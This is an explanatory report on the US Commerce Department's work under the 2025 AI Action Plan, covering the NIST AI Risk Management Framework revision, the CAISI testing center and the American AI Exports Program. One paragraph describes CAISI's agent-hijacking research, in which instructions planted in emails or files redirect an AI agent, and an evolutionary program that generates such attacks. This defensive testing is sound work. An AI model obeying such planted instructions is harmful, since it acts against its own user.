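# Howard Lutnick and the Commerce Department's work under the AI Action Plan: the NIST framework revision and the AI exports program

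## What the AI Action Plan asks of the Commerce Department

Howard Lutnick, the US Secretary of Commerce under President Donald Trump, deals with artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through three agencies in his department. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests AI models and writes technical standards and guidance, much of it voluntary. The International Trade Administration (ITA) helps American companies sell abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides whether to license exports of sensitive technology, including advanced chips.

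On 23 July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, a national strategy that assigned a large share of its tasks to Lutnick's department. One was for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide to finding and handling the risks of AI systems. Another was to collect complete packages of American AI and promote them to foreign buyers, which became the American AI Exports Program.

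### How the plan came about

The plan began with Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on 23 January 2025, in the first week of his second term. The order, which the legal database CounselStack reprints in *FEDERAL · 15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, gave the White House advisers for science and technology, for AI and cryptocurrency, and for national security 180 days to submit an action plan. The Secretary of Commerce was not among them, though they could bring in the heads of any agencies they thought relevant. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), under Michael Kratsios, led the drafting and oversees the implementation, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a background paper for a hearing that January. The public had sent in more than 10,000 comments.

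The plan has three pillars. "Accelerate AI Innovation" covers deregulation, open models, research and the testing of AI systems. "Build American AI Infrastructure" deals with data centers, electricity, chip factories and the workers to build them. "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security" combines the sale of American AI to friendly countries with tighter controls on what rivals can buy. In the plain-text copy in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), each pillar alternates short passages of argument with lists headed "Recommended Policy Actions", many of which name a lead agency.

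In a briefing for its outside advisory committee on 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) said the AI Action Plan recommends over 90 actions and directly names NIST in more than 25 of them. Elsewhere in Commerce, the office that manages federal subsidies for chip factories is to drop "extraneous" policy conditions from its projects. The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis are to study how AI affects jobs, and the department's telecommunications agency is to encourage small businesses to use open models.

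### Recommendations and executive orders

A recommendation in the plan has a different legal standing from an executive order. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* defines executive orders as presidential directives that require officials to take or stop some action. They carry numbers, appear in the Federal Register and cite the president's authority for issuing them. The AI Action Plan does none of these things itself. In a *Fact Sheet* (2025) on a later science initiative, the White House called the plan "a policy agenda". The January order required advisers to write a plan but did not make its recommendations binding.

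In practice, the difference between a recommendation and an order is limited, because a president can dismiss a cabinet secretary who ignores White House policy. A recommendation mostly leaves open timing and method. Congress can also give an agency duties by statute, which neither a plan nor an order can override.

Trump signed three executive orders on the day the plan came out. Each took up a theme from a different pillar, and two of them gave Commerce specific work:

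- **Executive Order 14318, on data center permitting.** The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on this order says that the Secretary of Commerce must launch an initiative to support qualifying projects with loans, grants, tax incentives or similar help. A data center qualifies if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new electric load, and chip factories and related energy projects can qualify as well. Commerce also has an environmental task: with the Interior Department, as CBCF's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) explains, it must consult on endangered species for whole categories of recurring construction, to speed up later reviews.
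- **Executive Order 14319, on "woke AI".** This one concerns what the government buys. Agencies may procure only those large language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The White House budget office writes the guidance, and the summary in AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) lists no special task for Commerce.
- **Executive Order 14320, on AI exports.** It created the American AI Exports Program, which Commerce carries out with the State Department and OSTP.

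The plan recommends that NIST revise the AI RMF, but none of the three executive orders directs it to. The order on "woke AI" comes closest. The plan lists the framework revision next to a change to procurement rules, under a heading about free speech and American values. Trump turned the procurement item into that order on the day the plan came out and left the framework revision as a recommendation.

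The January order does not fill the gap either. Its fifth section called for a review of actions that agencies had taken under President Joe Biden's AI order, which Trump had revoked. The framework was not one of those actions, because NIST published it nine months before Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023.

NIST probably needs no order to revise the framework. Congress told the agency to create it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and voluntary guidance is easier to rewrite than a regulation. The White House listed what to cut, but NIST has its own authority to make the cuts. House Science Committee staff described the instruction more softly than the plan does, writing that it "encourages" the revision, while the plan's own verb is "revise". The plan asks NIST only to "consider" developing a deepfake evaluation program into a formal guideline. It sets no deadline for revising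 the framework.

Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, gave NIST a firmer assignment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order told NIST and other agencies to develop a voluntary framework for AI companies to disclose their models. The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August 2026.

### The department's main tasks

Most of Commerce's work under the plan falls into five groups. The table gives one example of each, with its status in NIST's March 2026 briefing. The briefing covers only NIST's work, so it has no entry for the export program or chip controls.

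| Group | Example from the plan | Lead | Status, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards and guidance | Publish guidelines that help federal agencies evaluate AI systems themselves | NIST | Draft on automated evaluations out for comment until 31 March |
| Model testing | Evaluate Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points | NIST's model-testing center | Evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek complete |
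| Data center security | Write technical standards for high-security AI data centers | NIST, with the Pentagon, intelligence agencies and the National Security Council | Planning stage; workshop, gap analysis and draft standard still to come |
| Export promotion | Gather proposals for full-stack export packages from groups of companies | Commerce | Not in NIST's briefing |
| Export control | Explore location checks on advanced chips, to keep them out of countries of concern | Commerce, with OSTP and the National Security Council | Not in NIST's briefing |

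Testing had advanced furthest. The unit in charge, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), predates the plan. On 3 June 2025, in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had founded in 2023, would become CAISI. He kept it inside NIST, made it the industry's main government contact for testing, and had it focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Seven weeks later, the White House plan gave CAISI much of the same work, including the search for backdoors in foreign AI systems.

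NIST reported that by March 2026 CAISI had agreements giving it privileged access to some companies' models before and after release. The companies also waived their terms of service so that CAISI staff could try to break the models' safeguards. CAISI chairs a task force on national security questions whose members include the Energy Department, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health.

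Some of this research concerns agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent act against its user. CAISI built a replica of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It then built a program that develops attacks by evolutionary search, repeatedly varying them and keeping the more successful ones. The program also measures how much effort it takes to exploit each model. NIST told the committee that Chinese models had proved much more vulnerable than American ones.

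The briefing matches the agency's activities to the plan's wording, but some of those activities were already under way and should not count as results of the plan. For example, NIST listed the hijacking research under an Action Plan item, although CAISI's predecessor had published the first experiments in January 2025, six months before the plan.

The standards work was at an earlier stage. NIST had released outlines of two proposed standards, one on testing AI systems and one on documenting data sets and models, but still had to write the full drafts. It planned to release a first kit of tools, data and benchmarks for forensic examiners working on deepfakes in September 2026, and it was designing pilot projects in manufacturing and cybersecurity. The revised AI RMF appeared only on a closing page headed "Looking Ahead", which gave no date for it and also listed a "re-envisioned" consortium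 of outside organizations.

Under the plan, Commerce would both promote AI exports and tighten export controls. To promote exports, it would select consortia, or groups of companies that apply together, and the State Department and several federal finance and development agencies would then help close deals. The export packages would go to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". The plan also includes closer monitoring of places where buyers might divert chips to rivals, and new restrictions on components of chip-making machines. BIS handles the licenses, but the plan mentions it only in passing, in a remark that some countries have no resident export control officer.

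A single sale can involve both aims. The Commerce Department's *Artificial Intelligence* page features the department's approval of chip exports to G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia. Each may buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The department presented the decision as a way to extend American dominance in AI, but the companies needed its authorization before they could receive the chips.

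### From "AI" to "SI"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". This applies to letters, websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents, to the extent the law permits.

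In AI research, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. The order uses the term far more broadly. Dickey (2026) points out in *AI by any other name?* that the order borrows the existing statutory definition of AI, so for now "SI" covers exactly the same technologies. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people have set, from a modest forecasting program to the most advanced language model.

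Laws, regulations, contracts and older documents keep their wording unless someone amends them. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, expects the new term to spread through guidance and procurement papers while "AI" remains in state laws and international standards. Trump also gave the White House science adviser, Kratsios, 60 days to propose a statutory definition of SI and any related changes to existing laws.

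By 30 September, NIST had retitled its main AI web page, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*. CAISI was renamed CAISSI, and it requested comments under that name in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) on 24 November. The unit has had three names in about three years: the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, CAISI until the autumn of 2026, and CAISSI since. The American AI Exports Program was likewise renamed the American SI Exports Program.

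Elsewhere the change has been inconsistent. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms side by side on State Department and Energy Department pages in early December. NIST's retitled page still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its original name. The order does not require NIST to rename the 2023 document, but the instruction to use "SI" would apply to a revised edition because it would be a new publication.

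## Revising the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The AI RMF is a guide of about 40 pages for organizations that build, buy or use AI systems. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which directed NIST to develop the framework, also directs the agency to support standards and guidelines for testing AI training data and applications for bias, according to NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*.

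NIST presents the voluntary framework as a consensus document. More than 240 organizations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months, according to the *AI Risk Management Framework* page on the website of NIST's AI resource center. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023.

### How the framework works

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. Each organization decides how much risk to accept, but NIST advises safely stopping the development or deployment of a system when its risk is unacceptable, for example because severe harm is already occurring.

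The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should do its job accurately and consistently, be safe, and withstand attacks and failures. Its makers should be open about it and answer for it, and people should be able to understand how it works and what its output means. The system should also protect privacy and be "fair with harmful bias managed". These qualities can conflict. When data is scarce, for instance, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate, and the organization has to choose between the two and justify its choice.

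Fairness is the characteristic closest to the dispute over the revision. NIST distinguishes three kinds of bias, all of which can arise without prejudice or intent to discriminate. Systemic bias comes from institutions, society and data sets. Computational and statistical bias often results from unrepresentative samples. Human-cognitive bias affects how people interpret a system's output.

The practical part of the framework, called the Core, has four functions, which NIST divides into 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

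| Function | What the organization does | Subcategories | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibility and trains staff | 19 | Keep an inventory of AI systems (GOVERN 1.6) |
| Map | Describes a system's purpose, users and likely effects | 18 | Document the limits of a system's knowledge (MAP 2.2) |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | 22 | Evaluate security and resilience (MEASURE 2.7) |
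| Manage | Decides which risks to treat and responds to incidents | 13 | Be able to deactivate a system that performs badly (MANAGE 2.4) |

Each subcategory describes a result but leaves the method open, and an online companion, the AI RMF Playbook, suggests methods. Organizations can adopt all 72 subcategories or pick the ones they need. NIST expects most organizations to set up governance first, then map risks, then measure or manage them, and to repeat the work as the system and its uses change.

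### What the framework contains on the three subjects

In the text that AGORA reproduces, the AI Action Plan tells the Commerce Department, through NIST, to revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". Only diversity, equity, and inclusion appears in the framework by name, although the wording implies that all three subjects do. Outside its diagrams, AI RMF 1.0 contains neither "misinformation" nor "climate".

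The phrase "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" occurs twice in the framework. It appears in the heading of GOVERN 3, a category under which organizations prioritize such workforce processes when they map, measure and manage AI risks. It also appears in an appendix that lists experts in these areas among the people who may help design an AI system.

NIST would therefore need to make two edits if it read the instruction literally, but it would have many more passages to consider if it took "references" to include related ideas.

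- **Diversity and equity.** GOVERN 3.1 calls for a diverse team to inform decisions about risk, and lists demographics alongside disciplines, experience, expertise and backgrounds. MAP 1.2 applies a similar standard to the people who study the setting in which a system will operate. The executive summary warns that AI without proper controls can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes", and the section on fairness mentions "concerns for equality and equity".
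- **The environment.** The executive summary includes the environment and the planet among the things AI can harm, and it defines sustainability. MAP 1.1 lists effects on the planet among those to document. MEASURE 2.12 covers the environmental impact of training and managing models, and an appendix mentions the environmental impact of computing costs.
- **False content.** The framework deals with accuracy and reliability, which concern whether a system works correctly. It mentions "challenging risks related to generative AI" without describing them.

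Some of these passages would be awkward to cut. The second subcategory of GOVERN 3 covers who oversees AI systems and how people and machines divide the work. Deleting the whole category would remove this guidance, which has little to do with workforce diversity. NIST's definition of safety, which mentions danger to the environment, comes from an international standard that NIST cannot reword, though it could choose another definition.

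Misinformation does appear in a separate NIST document, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1, 2024), which applies the framework to systems that generate text, images and other content. The profile describes 12 risks. Under "Information Integrity", NIST warns that such systems could make it easier to run "large-scale dis- and mis-information campaigns". It treats "confabulation", in which a model confidently produces false statements by mistake, as a separate risk.

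The Profile also goes further on the environment than AI RMF 1.0, which has no passage on carbon emissions. It quotes an estimate that training a single large language model can emit as much carbon as 300 round-trip flights between San Francisco and New York, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) notes.

The plan names the framework but not the Profile. If NIST changed only the framework, the Profile's warning about misinformation would stay in place. But NIST wrote the Profile under Biden's 2023 AI order, so it falls within the review of Biden-era actions that Trump ordered in January 2025. NIST's numbering rules also treat the framework and its companion documents as one generation, so a major new edition of the framework would probably lead to a new Profile.

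### MEASURE 2.12 in practice

Suppose a bank plans to train a model to answer customers' questions and follows the framework on environmental impact. Under MAP 1.1, it records the system's expected effects, including on the planet. Under MEASURE 1.1, it chooses metrics, such as the electricity each training run uses and the emissions from generating it, and notes anything it cannot measure. Under MEASURE 2.12, it assesses and documents the results.

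Managers can then use those results under MANAGE 2.1, which covers the resources needed to manage a system's risks and whether a non-AI alternative would work. The bank might train a smaller model or buy cleaner power. It might also make no changes, because the framework sets no limit on emissions.

If NIST deleted MEASURE 2.12, the bank would probably still track its electricity use, since it pays the bill. But it would lose a prompt to examine and record environmental harm to other people. Rewording the subcategory to cover "energy and resource use" would keep most of the measurements but drop the environmental purpose. Similarly, removing the word "demographics" from GOVERN 3.1 would leave a recommendation for a team with varied expertise and backgrounds.

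### Progress on the revision

In its March 2026 briefing, NIST still listed the revised framework as future work. On 7 April it released a concept note for a new profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The note was an early outline of guidance for infrastructure operators and did not replace any part of AI RMF 1.0.

By June, NIST's main web page for the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, stated that version 1.0 "is being revised". The page offered that version for download and mentioned no draft of a new one. In August, a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary*, an online excerpt from the framework, said a revised version was "in progress". The notice repeated the White House instruction and identified AI RMF 1.0 as the document to change, but gave no date.

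NIST's announcements in November 2026 were about work other than the framework revision. On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on how organizations handle AI failures and attacks, which the Action Plan also covers. The report drew on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. A week later, NIST (2026) released a draft on attacks against machine learning systems and invited comments until 18 December. As of early December, more than 16 months after the plan called for a revision, version 1.0 still appears to be the current edition of the framework.

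The version number of the next edition will give some indication of its scope. Under the 2023 document's rules, minor changes would produce version 1.1 and a major revision version 2.0. NIST also promised to record every change in a public table and planned a review with formal input from the AI community by 2028, though the rules don't prevent an earlier revision.

### The arguments for and against

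The administration's stated reason for the revision is free speech. According to the plan, developers must build AI systems "with freedom of speech and expression in mind", and government policy must not interfere with that aim. The plan does not explain how NIST's guidance interferes. The argument is presumably that companies acting against misinformation have to decide which claims are false, so a federal warning about misinformation could encourage them to suppress lawful opinions on disputed political questions. The plan also calls for the government to buy AI that reflects truth "rather than social engineering agendas", which is the likely basis for removing references to DEI.

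The free speech argument fits the Generative AI Profile better than the framework, which never mentions misinformation. Even the Profile's description of the risk is about how easily deceptive material can be produced on a large scale, and it does not say which opinions are false. The argument also has no clear bearing on climate change, since measuring the emissions from a training run does not restrict what a model can say. The plan's passage on speech gives no separate reason for the part of the instruction on climate change.

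Opponents can object that the White House is editing technical guidance for political reasons. NIST developed the original framework through workshops, a concept paper and two public drafts, and it committed to updating it through "an open, transparent process". The instruction decides part of the result before any such process begins. If companies expect the text to change with each administration, they have less reason to build their procedures around it.

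In reply, the administration could point out that the framework already contains political and moral choices, including its support for equity and sustainability. Presidents have also influenced it before. NIST says the framework reflects the principles in Trump's December 2020 order on trustworthy AI in federal agencies. But NIST combined those principles with evidence and comments from many groups. Publishing the revision as a draft, with reasons for each change, would answer much of the objection about process.

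Another objection is that the edit would remove useful guidance on bias. A medical system that learns mainly from men's records and then misdiagnoses women is inaccurate, whatever one thinks of DEI programs, and its developer needs to compare results between groups to find the error. But the instruction does not mention bias, and NIST could carry it out without changing MEASURE 2.11, the subcategory on evaluating fairness and bias. The 2020 act also still directs NIST to work on bias testing, though Congress could change that through the reauthorization legislation the House Science Committee is considering. The plan itself calls for models free from "top-down ideological bias", and checking for that would also require measuring bias.

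NIST could remove misinformation from the Profile and keep its guidance on confabulation. Developers would then lose advice on people who deliberately use AI to deceive others, but would still have advice on models that invent facts. Cutting fairness testing along with DEI would do more damage than cutting DEI alone, and NIST has not said which it intends.

### Effects on companies and state laws

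After a new edition came out, companies could still measure emissions, test for bias and use version 1.0, and laws against discrimination would apply as before. The changes would mainly affect organizations that adopt NIST's current list as their default, especially those without specialists who would notice what was missing.

State laws can give the voluntary text some legal force. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025, offers a defense to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the most recent version of the Generative AI Profile or with another recognized framework. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires risk management programs from companies that use AI in important decisions such as hiring and lending. The act makes the latest version of the AI RMF one of the standards for judging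 whether a program is reasonable.

Because both laws refer to the newest version, a federal revision could change the state standard without a vote in either legislature. If NIST also revised the Profile, a Texas company might no longer need to address misinformation to rely on it. The effect would be more limited in Colorado, because the 2024 act itself requires companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A company there would have the same duty but less federal guidance on how to meet it, though it could use an international standard instead.

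## How the American AI Exports Program works

Unlike the framework revision, the American AI Exports Program is backed by an executive order that sets a deadline and assigns responsibilities. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Executive Order 14320) is meant to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on AI from US adversaries.

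### What the order requires

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 21 October 2025, to set up the program and invite proposals from groups of companies. Each proposal has to include a full-stack package with five layers:

1. Hardware such as chips and servers, together with data center storage, cloud services and networking
2. Data pipelines and labeling systems, which prepare the data that models use
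3. AI models and systems
4. Security for those models and systems
5. Applications for particular uses, such as health care, farming or software engineering

A foreign health ministry that wanted help reading X-rays, for example, would need computing power, a way to organize and label the images, a model that can interpret them, protection against intruders, and software that doctors can use. The program is meant to let the ministry get all of these through one American offer.

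Commerce must consult the State Department and OSTP when setting up the program. When it selects packages, it also consults the Energy Department and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. State leads on financing because the Secretary of State chairs the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, an interagency committee that coordinates federal financing tools for the chosen packages. Commerce's later request for comments in the Federal Register lists those tools: loans and loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance, technical assistance and feasibility studies.

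### From the order to the call for proposals

Commerce announced the program on the day of the deadline (International Trade Administration, *Press Releases*, 2025) but was not ready to take proposals. Instead, it published 28 questions for the public, including whether each consortium should have a lead company and when foreign companies should be able to join. Comments were originally due on 28 November, but Commerce extended the period after companies asked for more time. It received 238 comments.

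The International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (16 March 2026) describes two kinds of consortium. A pre-set consortium is a standing team that can supply all five layers and needs no buyer when it applies. An on-demand consortium forms around a specific deal and supplies only the layers that deal needs. The on-demand option is looser than the executive order's requirement that proposals include a full-stack package.

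The call for proposals opened on 1 April, more than five months after the order's deadline. The March announcement had included both kinds of consortium in the call, but the April notice accepted only pre-set ones and left on-demand ones for later. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* had already described the rollout in March as delayed and "sometimes marred by confusion".

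### What an application had to contain

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the rules for consortia. Each consortium names one "anchor member", which files the proposal and deals with the government. The anchor must be an American company with its main place of business in the United States and experience selling abroad, and it cannot be the subsidiary of a foreign parent. There is no minimum or maximum number of members, and a company can belong to several consortia.

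In its proposal, the consortium had to:

- list its members, their owners and the layers they supply
- describe the whole package, including its privacy and security measures
- name at least one target country or region, and the foreign competition there
- explain who would build, own, operate and support the system
- state what federal help it wanted
- argue that the package serves the national interest
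- identify anything likely to raise export-control problems, and describe its compliance program

Letters of intent from buyers were optional. A consortium could therefore apply with a target market and a plan but no customer.

In each layer, the company that supplies the largest share by value must belong to the consortium. Smaller suppliers can remain subcontractors and do not always have to be named in the proposal.

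Further rules limit foreign content and ownership. They refer to "countries of concern", a category in US law that includes China.

| Part of the package | Main rule |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Meets the content test if at least 51 percent of its value is US content; applicants must disclose products from companies tied to countries of concern |
| Data, security and applications | No member supplying these layers may have its base in a country of concern or be under majority ownership from one |
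| AI models | Americans must own and control at least 51 percent of the company that owns the model |
| Open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves | A foreign developer is acceptable if a qualifying American company deploys and supports the model, but developers from countries of concern are not |
| Everyone in the consortium | No members, subcontractors or local partners from countries of concern |

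Under these rules, an American company could build a package around a French open-weight model but not around one from DeepSeek. A package can qualify with less than 51 percent US content in its hardware, and meeting that threshold does not guarantee that it will qualify. "US content" refers to the value of manufacturing in the United States, and many chips designed by American companies are made in Taiwan. Commerce may also ask a consortium to adjust its hardware if the US content is too low.

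Under one larger exception, Commerce can allow a foreign company to supply the largest share of the hardware layer, the AI models, or both, as a "National Champion Enterprise". The company can have this role only in a package for its own country, and only if Commerce finds that its participation serves the US national interest. For example, a telecommunications company could provide the data centers for a package in its home market, with American companies supplying most of the rest. The name can be confusing because Stan (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that used "national champions" for the American companies the administration planned to promote.

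### How Commerce judges the proposals

Proposals go first to the National SI Center (formerly the National AI Center), an ITA office for AI exports. ITA planned to check each proposal for completeness within 14 business days and decide on it within 60 days after that. The Secretary of Commerce makes the final decision, so the choice of packages was formally Lutnick's, though other departments advised on it.

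The decision rests on a "national interest determination" with four considerations:

- whether the proposal meets the program's rules
- whether it could advance the aims of the executive order
- how it handles national security risks, including who will use the technology and for what
- whether its cybersecurity matches American standards, such as NIST's, or comparable ones

Commerce gives these criteria no fixed weights and does not rank the proposals against each other. It also set no limit on the number of winners. According to the notice, the department will designate every proposal it finds to be in the national interest, and unsuccessful applicants can revise and resubmit their proposals.

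Under the notice, a proposal is generally stronger if the target market has proven demand and if American involvement could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. Commerce can still approve packages for any foreign market.

### What designation brings

A designated package goes on a public "menu" that American officials can show to foreign governments and companies. The consortium must be able to supply all five layers of the package, but buyers do not have to take them all.

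Designation can also bring government help with a specific deal. Officials may introduce the companies to foreign decision-makers, argue for their bid and present the package at government events. BIS may give priority to license applications linked to the package. Commerce can refer the consortium to federal lenders and insurers and coordinate the agencies involved. The government provides "one or more" of these benefits when officials consider it in the US interest, so a consortium might not get all of them.

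The International Trade Administration said the program does not guarantee an export license, financing, insurance or a particular form of advocacy, and that a foreign buyer may choose another supplier. Commerce can also support a consortium's American rivals in the same market. The consortium pays its own application costs and is not exempt from antitrust law.

Priority in licensing affects how soon BIS reviews an application, but not whether BIS approves it. A faster review could still matter a great deal to a company whose customer is waiting for chips. A financing referral gets a consortium to a lending agency sooner, but each agency applies its own standards.

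### The 33 packages

Consortia had submitted 78 applications by the deadline of 30 June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). Commerce had planned to review proposals as they came in. Under its timetable, even a complete application that arrived on the last day should have had an answer by about 19 September. Commerce made its first designations roughly two months later, on 16 November, when it designated 33 of the 78.

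*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one package. Salesforce, a business software company, provides its cloud system, Hyperforce, as the base. Informatica handles data governance, and AI agents run on Salesforce's own xGen models or on other companies' models. Customers use the agents through Salesforce's Agentforce platform. In this package, "full-stack" seems to mean a business software service that includes everything it runs on. The buyer would probably rent computing power through the cloud rather than receive any chips.

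Nvidia's package is at the other end of the range, with more than 50 companies. Nvidia is best known for the chips that most AI developers use, so it needs partners for much of the rest of the stack. With that many members, the "full-stack" package is probably a catalog from which a buyer can assemble a system. Nvidia's rival AMD takes part in eleven packages, which the rules permit. Foreign buyers therefore have fewer separate sets of suppliers to choose from than there are packages.

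OpenAI is the only member of its package. The largest supplier in every layer must belong to the consortium, so OpenAI has to count as the main supplier of all five layers, including hardware. It can do so without manufacturing chips, because the hardware layer includes cloud services and Commerce promised to interpret the layers "expansively". OpenAI could therefore buy computing capacity from other companies and resell it as part of its own service. "Full-stack" would then mean that the customer deals with one supplier, even though the service runs on other companies' equipment.

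The three packages would carry different risks for the buyer and for the United States. *America's AI Exports Program*, a set of recommendations from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that cloud services run by American companies are faster to set up than new data centers and easier to control. The operator can check who its customers are and cut off access if they misuse the system. Once chips belong to a foreign buyer, the seller loses most of that control. But a government that worries about depending on the United States may object to the operator's power to cut it off.

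Commerce set 30 November as the opening date for on-demand applications. These could suit specialized companies that have a customer but cannot provide all five layers, either themselves or through partners. IFP had recommended going further and letting American companies apply alone. OpenAI's package suggests that a large company able to arrange every layer itself can already meet the consortium requirement.

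### Would the deals happen anyway?

The main criticism of the design is that the government may promote sales that companies would have made without it. Winter-Levy and Tawil make this case in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, published in Just Security before the June deadline. They support the aim of competing with China, but they think Commerce left applicants to make the most important strategic choice, which countries to focus on. The first project marketed as part of the program was a data center in South Korea, a close ally where American technology companies already do business.

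American companies export a lot without the program. IFP reports that as of 2025 they accounted for more than half of the investment in AI data centers outside the United States. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, which supports the program, notes that American chip companies make about three-quarters of their sales abroad. Some markets may still be poorly served, so Commerce needs some way to tell which deals need help.

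Winter-Levy and Tawil propose that Commerce explain its criteria more fully and publish a list of priority countries, concentrating on large "swing states" that might otherwise adopt Chinese systems. For on-demand deals, they want companies to identify the specific obstacle they face and explain how federal help would remove it. Such help would be useful, for instance, if a foreign bank wanted to buy an American system but could not get insurance against political risk, and unnecessary if the bank was about to sign anyway.

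In rare cases, they would have the government start the process itself. Commerce and the US Trade and Development Agency, which pays for feasibility studies, would turn a foreign partner's needs into a clear request, and American companies would compete to meet it. The foreign partner would choose the winner. This would keep officials from designing a package that nobody wants.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, had given similar advice the previous December, when it recommended saving public money for strategically important exports that the private market would not deliver. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* explains that such gaps exist because buyers may not be able to judge the technology, sellers may struggle to coordinate or find financing, and companies prefer lucrative markets to strategic ones. These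 gaps are a reason to have an exports program, but also to target it more narrowly than Commerce has.

The department makes a broader case for the program. In the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals for American AI Exports* (2026), Under Secretary William Kimmitt, who heads the agency, said the program would support well-paid American jobs and help ensure that the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology and standards. On this view, a sale to an ally is worth promoting even if the ally was already likely to buy American, because the sale strengthens the whole system. A standing menu could also help buyers who do not know which companies to approach.

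The program's design gives Commerce another defense. Designation commits no money, and lenders still examine each deal, so approving a package that needs little help costs the government little at that stage. The hint about swaying undecided buyers also shows that Commerce had considered the problem. But it is only a preference, and officials' time is limited. The critics' proposal to ask what is blocking each deal would be easy to adopt, and it would especially suit the on-demand track, where applicants already have a particular sale in mind.

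Winter-Levy and Tawil acknowledge that targeting has drawbacks. Deals that cannot happen without government support are also the most likely to fail commercially, and the countries where China is a serious competitor are often the most anxious to avoid depending on either China or the United States.

That anxiety could limit the program more than its selection rules do. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) argues that the program's success may depend on how it responds to governments that want control over their own AI. France, for example, moved its health data service from Microsoft to a domestic provider after years of controversy over possible US access to the data. The exception for foreign national champions partly addresses this concern by letting a local company supply the data centers or the models. IFP suggests keeping data in the buyer's country and encrypting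 it during processing, which would address other concerns.

### Capacity and results so far

The government may also lack the people and money to promote packages everywhere. IFP points out that American officials spent about a year in intensive talks on AI agreements with the United Arab Emirates, and doubts that they could repeat this in dozens of countries at once. ITA operates in 80 markets, and its staff there now have 33 packages to explain. The center meant to coordinate the work is also new, and an October 2026 version of ITA's *National SI Center* (2026) page still described Commerce as "establishing" it.

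Federal financing is limited as well. IFP estimates that the two main federal lenders, the Development Finance Corporation and the Export-Import Bank, can use about $305 billion over six years for projects of every kind. The largest American cloud companies expected to invest about $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. Federal loans are therefore unlikely to change these companies' overall plans, though a guarantee or insurance policy could matter to a single project in a risky market.

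It is not clear whether anyone has bought a package through the program yet. As of early December 2026, the first designations were less than three weeks old, which is little time to negotiate a large contract. The South Korean project predates the designations, so it cannot have resulted from them. The large chip agreement in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) is a partnership with the Qatari government, and Commerce did not announce it as a sale from the menu.

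When sales come, their announced value will be a poor measure of the program's success. IFP cites a planned one-gigawatt data center in Kenya, a project of Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 that had reportedly stalled. It recommends tracking how soon data centers begin operating, how much of their capacity customers use and whether those customers renew their contracts. These figures would not show whether a sale needed federal help unless Commerce also recorded what was holding up each deal before the department stepped in.

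## Lutnick's public case and his use of export controls

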